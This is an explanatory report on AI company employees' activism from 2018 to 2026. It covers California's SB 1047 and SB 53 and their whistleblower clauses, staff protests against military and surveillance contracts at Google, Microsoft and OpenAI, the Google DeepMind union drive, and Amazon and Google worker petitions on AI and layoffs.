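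Most of the bill set safety duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and of expensive modified versions of those models. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol stating when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable.

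Developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations.

SB 1047 could have stopped a particular model from reaching customers and would have required developers to plan for halting a model's training, but it was not a pause or moratorium. The Assembly committee stressed that it did not ban models above a certain size or require a state licence to build them.

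### AI company staff against their employers

On 9 September 2024, after both chambers had passed the bill, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The signatories included Leike, Kokotajlo, Hinton and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

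Staff who signed the letter on California's bill warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. They supported binding rules on development and deployment but did not ask for either to be slowed.

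Citing the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co reported that 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Only one current employee of any AI company had openly signed the June letter on the right to warn. Employees may have been more willing to sign in September because OpenAI had by then withdrawn most of its non-disparagement terms, and because they could support a public bill without revealing anything confidential.

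Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly for others to build on. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that it opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. According to ThePrint, the company also feared that a state law would create legal uncertainty.

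On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but stressed that it was not certain of this. Legislators had already adopted many of the amendments Anthropic had proposed. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described the company and Elon Musk, owner of the AI developer xAI, as cautious supporters.

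Opponents attacked the bill's liability provisions and its duties to test models, but said little about its whistleblower clauses. LAist noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lengthy letters about the bill without dwelling on those clauses, and Google declined to comment on them. Supporters answered that the $100 million threshold would exempt almost all start-ups. Opponents countered that start-ups depend on free models from large companies, which might stop releasing them if they could be liable for what others did with the models.

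Unions including SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions also backed the bill, although its safety requirements did not cover layoffs or pay.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

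In a press release from the bill's sponsors, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while legislators could still make changes (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

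Newsom's main objection had some merit, because size is a crude measure of a model's danger. But it did not apply to the whistleblower section, which would have let employees of large developers report a dangerous model of any size. His veto blocked that section along with the rest of the bill, and his veto message did not mention it.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025. Newsom signed that bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

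SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

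Newsom had objected to a threshold based on computing power in 2024, yet SB 53 still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the 2024 bill, it does not require developers to hire auditors or build in a shutdown capability, and it does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Large developers must, however, follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to halt work on a model that proves too dangerous, the attorney general can fine it for breaking the promise. The company may still change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

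In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) had asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to accept compliance with other governments' frameworks. SB 53 grants a limited version of this request by allowing the state to let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

### Which of the four principles became law

The whistleblower clauses of SB 53 protect employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees don't need to show that the company broke a law, so the clauses partly address the central complaint of the June 2024 letter. But they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate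 officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. An engineer who trains models but has no risk duties still relies on the older protection for reporting violations of the law, which the letter's signatories had found inadequate.

California has enacted part of the first principle. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting such dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The law does not give anyone a right to criticise the company in public. At OpenAI, that freedom depends on the company's May 2024 promises not to enforce non-disparagement terms or cancel vested equity. California's Silenced No More Act goes further on harassment and discrimination, which workers may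 talk about even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

SB 53 comes closest to the second principle. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Employees can also go straight to the attorney general. But the law does not require the company to prove that the channel is anonymous, and it provides no independent expert body to receive complaints. It also does not mention former employees, who made up eight of the 13 signatories.

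The third principle, openness to public criticism, is not law. In 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson told LAist that the company considered "rigorous debate" essential and that its whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues, including with government agencies. This falls short of a commitment to let current staff take their concerns to the press.

Neither SB 53 nor the changes OpenAI announced in the spring of 2024 include the fourth principle. SB 53 does not list the public or the press as protected recipients, so it does not protect an employee who gives confidential evidence to a newspaper after a report leads nowhere.

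Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can issue temporary orders against retaliation and must consider whether retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* faulted the law for lacking proper remedies and a time limit for claims. The criticism is partly fair, because the law provides for court orders and legal fees but sets no damages of its own, leaving employees to seek those under other statutes.

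The public cannot yet see whether anyone has used these protections. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will not begin publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that even state legislators may receive incident reports that omit what companies call trade secrets.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI safety laws. On 3 September 2026 their sponsors joined Wiener in calling on all frontier AI laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Neither group of staff had requested this in 2024. The sponsors said the framework would not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

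## Staff letters against military and surveillance uses of AI, 2018 to 2026

The AI company staff who backed SB 1047 wanted a law that would bind every large developer. Since 2018, other employees have asked their own companies to turn down particular customers, mostly armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. They objected to certain uses of AI and rarely to its development. The best-known demand came from Google staff over drones, and Amazon staff made another over facial recognition.

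### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google supplied software that recognised objects in video for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* noted that the programme could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

In spring 2018 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. In *We work for Google* (2018), the version The Guardian printed, they said Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel Project Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". More than 3,000 people had signed by 5 April, when the newspaper ran the letter. The total later passed 4,000, and some 400 outside academics and researchers published a letter in support, according to The Week's *Project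 Maven*.

The signatories expected Google to argue that its rivals did similar work. They replied that participation by Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", and that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

Google answered that it had limited the work to "non-offensive purposes" and was using only open-source software available to any of its cloud customers. This may have been accurate, but it did not meet the objection, because software that picks out objects for an analyst can also help someone choose a target, whatever the supplier intended. Around a dozen employees resigned in May, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*.

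Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Casilli (2018), who had signed the academics' letter, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* that Google still intended to work with the military. Staff therefore got most of their first request and only part of their second. Google did leave Maven, but it let the contract run out instead of cancelling it.

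Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to Nolan (2026) in the Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The company had made the promise to the public, so no one had a contract to enforce. Google's military business had also grown again. The Next Web lists a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and the supply of Gemini, Google's main AI model, to three million Pentagon personnel.

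Maven continued without Google. According to the Center for AI Safety, by March 2026 the system combined satellite and drone surveillance, radar, GPS data and social media feeds, and let the military choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out in one program. The group cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that once needed 2,000. The staff campaign changed what Google did for some years, but there is no sign that it held back the technology.

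### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft staff campaigned for longer and won a narrower concession. Their campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after Microsoft's cloud service. In May 2024 it petitioned against the company's Israeli government contracts, and protests followed on Microsoft's campus and elsewhere. Microsoft had fired or police had arrested a dozen employees after protests, according to an Associated Press report carried by The New Arab.

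On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In his message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms forbid such use. The reviewers did not look at the customer's data, but they found support for parts of The Guardian's story in Microsoft's own financial records, documents and emails.

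It is hard to say how much the staff campaign contributed. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaching its customers' privacy, and gave the protesters no credit. The timing supports Smith's account, because the petition had been public for 15 months before Microsoft opened the review. The AP reported in February 2025 on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, but the company did not cut off the unit then. Unlike the AP's report, The Guardian's story alleged a specific breach of Microsoft's terms.

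On the other hand, Smith addressed the decision to employees, began by acknowledging that many of them cared about the subject, and had already discussed it at a staff meeting. The campaign probably made the story harder for Microsoft to ignore, but the evidence doesn't show that protesters forced the company's decision.

The decision fell well short of what the petition asked for. It affected one unit, Israel's Unit 8200, and Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. It may also have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian's sources, in a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August story and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The digital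 rights group EFF called Microsoft's decision a positive step, and said neither Google nor Amazon had given a substantive answer to its questions about their human rights promises.

### Anthropic's refusal and "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models in classified operations. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was concerned that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

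During the dispute, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to "continue to refuse" the Department of War's demands for permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". The request covered only those two uses, so a company could have granted it and still sold AI to the military for planning, translation or logistics.

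In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes, the signatories also argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's "fear that the other will give in", a tactic that works only while neither knows where the other stands. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival without advancing its principles. If staff at both companies showed publicly that they would object, executives could refuse with less fear of being undercut. In 2018, by contrast, Google's staff had simply declared that their rivals' conduct was no excuse.

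The open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories gave their names. The total was close to 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and eventually nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini. Employees of the rival companies, signing as individuals, backed Anthropic in a court brief. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft joined the wider letter campaign, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon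 demands for AI weapons use*.

OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, then signed a contract that allowed "all lawful use" of its models. The Center for AI Safety reads the contract as permitting autonomous "kill chains", the sequence from choosing a target to striking it. Some staff protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics, left. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

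That was a concession, but its value is hard to measure. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only part of the text, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Staff dissent and the boycott also happened together, so people outside OpenAI can't easily separate their effects.

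### Google's classified contract

On 27 April more than 600 Google staff, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, called on Pichai to reject a proposed deal that would put Gemini on classified military systems, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their letter as warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Their demand was broader than the one staff made in February, because they wanted Google to refuse all classified work, not only surveillance and autonomous weapons.

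Staff drew the line at classified work because a supplier can do little to enforce limits on uses it cannot see. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and "limited visibility" into them, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

Google signed within days. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to adjust or remove its technical safeguards if they block a lawful government use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged the deal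 "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. A spokeswoman said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google and its critics therefore disagree largely about who decides what counts as appropriate. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, an operator can hardly review them meaningfully. If so, a military could keep a person in the process and still leave most of the decision to software. The public evidence does not show that Google's models have selected targets on their own. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to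 run on weapons such as drones, but worried more about the precedent for later models.

The letter had grown to about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to the same researcher, but Google did not reverse its decision. Four times as many people had signed in 2018, and current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why their influence had declined. Layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and some companies believed AI might replace engineers altogether. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest, which made organising harder. Many staff did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

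Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing one contract. By April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to drive Anthropic out of the whole defence supply chain, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted the terms. Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks and would not keep AI out of classified networks. Both points weaken the case that a single company's staff can prevent a military use, but they are less effective as a reply to employees who simply don't want to take part.

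Some of those employees left. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal, partly by drafting a framework of limits for government contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and then it signed. Turner also writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, maintained afterwards that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a London engineer, resigned in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes Kirsch as saying that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. Google replied that employees have dedicated channels for ethical concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation.

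Biddle (2026) stressed in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left over current military contracts, not fear of an AI apocalypse. Liguori made the same distinction in an interview described in HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, saying that talk of "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Liguori also doubted the value of petitions, saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

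### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London headquarters had already begun a union drive, a stronger step than a letter. WIRED traces the drive to February 2025, when Google dropped its weapons pledge. Staff also objected to the company's work for Israel, including Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud services and AI. Google had fired US employees who protested against Nimbus in 2024. It has said the project was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work.

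On 5 May 2026, about a week after the Pentagon deal, the organisers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as joint representatives of roughly 1,000 staff. According to the CWU, 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the request. That figure does not measure support in the wider workforce, because the staff as a whole had not voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

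AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that, according to the CWU, the workers wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military". They also wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics oversight body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* adds that they would seek assurances about layoffs caused by automation, the only one of these demands about job security. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

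In a letter to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) on 19 May, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily. A spokesperson told AFP that the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The unions then had to wait 20 working days, or longer if both sides agreed, before they could try to force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months.

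After the talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising WIRED's report, quotes a CWU official's complaint that Google had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to staff on both sides of the question. In an email to colleagues that day, the organisers wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". This went further than the earlier letters, which dealt only with deployment, but the organisers did not ask for development to slow down.

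At the start of December staff were still waiting to vote. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the unions would represent 1,200 people. Although Steinhorn's newsletter comes from a labour-side agency and is openly sympathetic to the organisers, it sets out Google's main legal argument, that staff may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

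If recognition comes through the committee, Google has a strong case for refusing to bargain over the ethical demands. A British employer and a union can agree to bargain over much more than pay, including how the employer allocates work, which could cover a right to refuse certain projects. But Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that a union can compel recognition only for pay, hours and holidays. Because Google refused voluntary recognition, the unions could win the ballot and still be unable to make it discuss the Pentagon.

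A British collective agreement is also weaker than the contracts Hollywood's unions signed. Unless the text says otherwise, which it rarely does, the agreement is binding "in honour only", and a union whose employer breaks it has to rely on industrial action. DeepMind's staff might be better placed than most to threaten that. Their skills are scarce, and Steinhorn reports that the company has avoided layoffs for years because it fears losing people. Liguori argued that Gemini and its rivals need constant maintenance and that their makers could not withstand a strike, but added that no strike was close.

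Google has meanwhile made concessions on the parts of the dispute least related to its military contracts. In November it agreed to let another union, Prospect, meet its UK employees and talk to them about joining. Google said it did so to comply with a new law on union access, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*.

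The other change concerns the freedom to criticise. When Liguori resigned, she published a DeepMind employment contract whose non-disparagement clause had no end date, similar to the terms OpenAI dropped in 2024. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of reporting by The Washington Post, says Google has removed the indefinite ban from new contracts and does not enforce such limits on former staff. Current employees want Google to change their existing contracts too, because it could withdraw a promise not to enforce the clause. Steinhorn reports that Google is considering this.

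## Amazon's letter on the speed of AI and Google's petition on jobs

Job security was a minor theme in the campaigns against military contracts, but it matters far more in two campaigns by staff of Amazon and Google, which build AI and have also cut many thousands of jobs. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon workers signed an open letter that criticised, among other things, the speed of the company's AI programme, but they never said how much slower it should go. In July 2026 the Alphabet Workers Union gave Google's executives a petition with more than 4,500 signatures asking for better treatment in layoffs. Its demands did not concern the pace of AI.

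### Who signed the Amazon letter

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, wrote the letter. The group formed about a decade ago to push Amazon towards stricter climate commitments. In 2019 it led a walkout that pressed Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, into a public climate pledge, according to Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *موظفو «أمازون» يواجهون سباق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times report.

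The group addressed the letter to Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, and his senior team. Signers had to give contact details so the group could check that they worked at Amazon. The group promised never to publish their names or pass them to the company. Once 1,000 employees had signed, it would list only their job titles and departments. This protects people with common jobs, since many entries read only "SDE II", an Amazon grade of software engineer, but it does less for someone whose entry names a small team.

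Because of the anonymity, outsiders have to trust the group's own checks. Kanchwala (2025), in *'Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth'*, reported 1,039 signatures on 1 December. The group's page later showed 1,235 from Amazon and 4,034 from outside the company. Those from outside were on a separate solidarity statement, and the signers included students as well as staff of Microsoft, Google and Meta.

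Software engineers are the largest group on the Amazon list. The list also includes staff of Amazon's AGI division (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most mental work), warehouse pickers, and cashiers at Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. Some signatories drive for delivery firms that contract with Amazon, so not all 1,235 are Amazon employees. Others are directors or manage teams of engineers. Section 7 probably doesn't cover them, which gave them an extra reason to want anonymity.

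### What the Amazon letter asked for

The signatories warned that an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development" would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the planet. They also objected to the speed of deployment, expressing "serious concerns" about what they called an aggressive rollout. An earlier draft, *Bring AI Hype Back Down To Earth*, compared the industry's behaviour to a Cold War arms race.

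None of the three demands that follow specifies a speed, a date by which Amazon should slow down, a maximum model size or a danger that should make it stop. NextShark's *Amazon workers say AI push threatens democracy and the world* reported that the signatories had urged the company to slow deployment, but this presents their criticism as a request they didn't make. The group summarized its aim as "a responsible rollout of AI".

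Under the heading "No AI with dirty energy", the signatories first demanded a public plan to run every data centre on renewable power at all hours. The power had to be local and "additional", meaning it came from new wind or solar farms rather than existing ones that would have supplied somebody else. They also wanted Amazon to stop making custom AI tools that help oil and gas companies drill faster, and to publish a detailed path to its climate targets. They wrote that Amazon's yearly emissions had grown by roughly 35% since 2019, although it had promised to reach net zero by 2040.

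Of the three demands, this one would probably have slowed AI the most. A company that had to match every hour of its data centres' consumption with new renewable power nearby could expand only as fast as new wind farms, solar panels and batteries were built. But the signatories did not present the demand as a way to slow AI, and they set no deadline, so Amazon could have accepted it as a distant target and kept building at the same rate.

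Under the second demand, "No AI without employee voices", Amazon would set up working groups of non-managers across the company. These would have "significant ownership" over each organisation's goals, "how or if" it used AI, and AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes. They would also look for ways to limit harms such as environmental damage. The word "if" makes this a large request. Taken literally, the demand would let a group of engineers or warehouse workers stop a round of layoffs, a power that even a unionised American workforce rarely has. But the signatories didn't define "significant ownership", so Amazon could have claimed to meet the demand by creating an advisory committee.

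The group cited precedents from other workplaces, including the Hollywood contracts and committees through which nurses oversee AI in some hospitals. Unions that could bargain with an employer had won most of these, whereas Amazon's office staff depended on the company's goodwill.

The third demand was that Amazon not supply AI for "violence, surveillance, or mass deportation", similar to the limits Google and Microsoft staff have sought on military work.

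The signatories' complaints about jobs mostly concerned existing conditions. Jassy had told staff that he expected AI agents to let Amazon employ fewer people, and that the remaining jobs would be "even more exciting and fun". The signatories described higher output targets, shorter deadlines, orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes and little investment in careers. They added that warehouse staff had faced faster work, surveillance and injuries.

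These complaints also gave the signatories better legal cover than Microsoft's protesters had, because shorter deadlines and layoffs are working conditions.

### Amazon's answer and what it did next

*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser, who called the claim that the company had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false". Glasser cited two nuclear power agreements and investment in more than 600 renewable energy projects. But Amazon's emissions had risen by 6% in the previous year, partly because it was building data centres so quickly. A rise in one year doesn't prove that Amazon has dropped its 2040 target, but it supports the signatories' point that AI was making the target harder to reach.

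On jobs, Glasser referred Fortune to an October memo by Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources. In it, Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and told staff that it let companies innovate much faster. Neither reply addressed the working groups.

Galetti had written the memo to explain why Amazon was cutting about 14,000 corporate jobs, 4% of its 350,000 office workers. Reuters had reported the day before that the total might reach 30,000. In January 2026, two months after the letter, Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in the United States, Britain and India, which brought the total to 30,000. The letter therefore seems to have made no difference to the number of cuts. Hindustan Times' *As Amazon lays off 16,000 employees, here's the email it sent* printed Galetti's message to those affected, which gave them 90 days on full pay without having to work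 and offered severance pay.

Amazon's spending rose in the year after its staff complained of warp speed. It had spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months of 2025, mainly on its cloud business, a rate of about $120 billion a year. For 2026, Rosner-Uddin gives an expected total of around $220 billion, most of it for data centres, which is nearly twice the 2025 rate.

In June 2026 some of the group's members then spoke at a hearing in Seattle on limits to data centres (Fortune, 2026). *‘Workers need to be involved in these conversations’* (Collins, 2026) reports that Amazon began investigating some of the employees and said it "may or may not take action based on what we find". Three software engineers filed a civil rights complaint alleging that Amazon had retaliated against legally protected political speech, according to *Amazon workers facing possible discipline after supporting data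 centre limits* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026). They also accuse the company of threatening to dismiss them. Civil rights law may suit such a case better than labour law, because section 7 gives little protection to employees who speak as citizens about their employer's construction plans.

By November the group had more than 1,000 members and was handing out leaflets in Seattle, where Amazon has about 50,000 office workers. One senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that questioning Amazon's direction had become taboo. Eliza Pan, a former Amazon programme manager who helps run the group, argued that demands to restrain OpenAI and Anthropic should cover Amazon too, and called for legislation.

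Amazon has made some concessions, mainly to communities near its data centres, but none has given employees a say over AI. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, announced more than $1 billion over five years for those communities, and the company promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. Staff remained sceptical because Amazon was also developing a huge gas-fired power station in Texas.

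### Google's petition

In January 2023 Google cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce. By March almost 1,400 employees had signed a petition in response, addressed to Sundar Pichai. It asked Google to freeze hiring, seek volunteers before making anyone redundant, give laid-off colleagues priority for vacancies and let people finish leave they had already arranged (The Star, *Google employees petition Sundar Pichai for better handling of job cuts*, 2023). The organisers had met in an online chat group that staff set up after the cuts, and several unions supported them, including the Alphabet Workers Union (Fortune, 2023).

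The Alphabet Workers Union later started its own campaign, and its *Googlers for Job Security* gives a dated history. The union held forums in August 2024 to agree on its demands and launched a petition inside Google on 7 January 2025, with a little over 400 signatures. Nearly 1,500 people had signed by the time Shibu reported on it in *Over 1,300 Google Employees Have Signed a New Petition*, and more than 2,000 had signed when the union delivered it that April. Google gave no substantive response, according to Quartz (2026). The union kept collecting signatures, reached 3,800 by April 2026 and delivered the petition again in July.

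The campaign covers Google's offices in the United States and Canada, and makes four demands:

- **Guaranteed severance.** Everyone Google lays off should get at least the package it offered in January 2023. The union complains that packages have shrunk since then.
- **Buyouts first.** Google should offer voluntary exit packages before any compulsory layoffs, on terms no worse than the guaranteed severance.
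- **Severance as leave.** Staff should be able to take the money as extended paid leave instead of a lump sum. The union added this in September 2025 because employees on work visas may have only a few months after a layoff to find a new job. Staying on the payroll also preserves health insurance.
- **No rating quotas.** Google should stop making performance ratings fit a fixed distribution. The union argues that its review system, known as GRAD, allows only a set percentage of staff to receive each grade.

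Google denies that it forces ratings into a distribution, according to TechSpot. The dispute matters because a low rating can cost someone their job. Nobel Barakat, a Google engineer, described colleagues working longer and longer days, hoping to avoid a sudden bad review.

None of the Google petition's four demands would restrict AI, and Google could grant them all and still double its AI budget. The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ, demanding a floor under their jobs* (2026) describes the campaign as less about resisting AI than about who bears its costs. Guaranteed severance would make layoffs more expensive and might discourage a few, but the extra cost would be small beside the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet planned to invest in 2026.

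Section 7 clearly covers the demands because they are about pay, layoffs and ratings. But the Alphabet Workers Union, which now has about 1,400 members, still cannot make Google negotiate over them.

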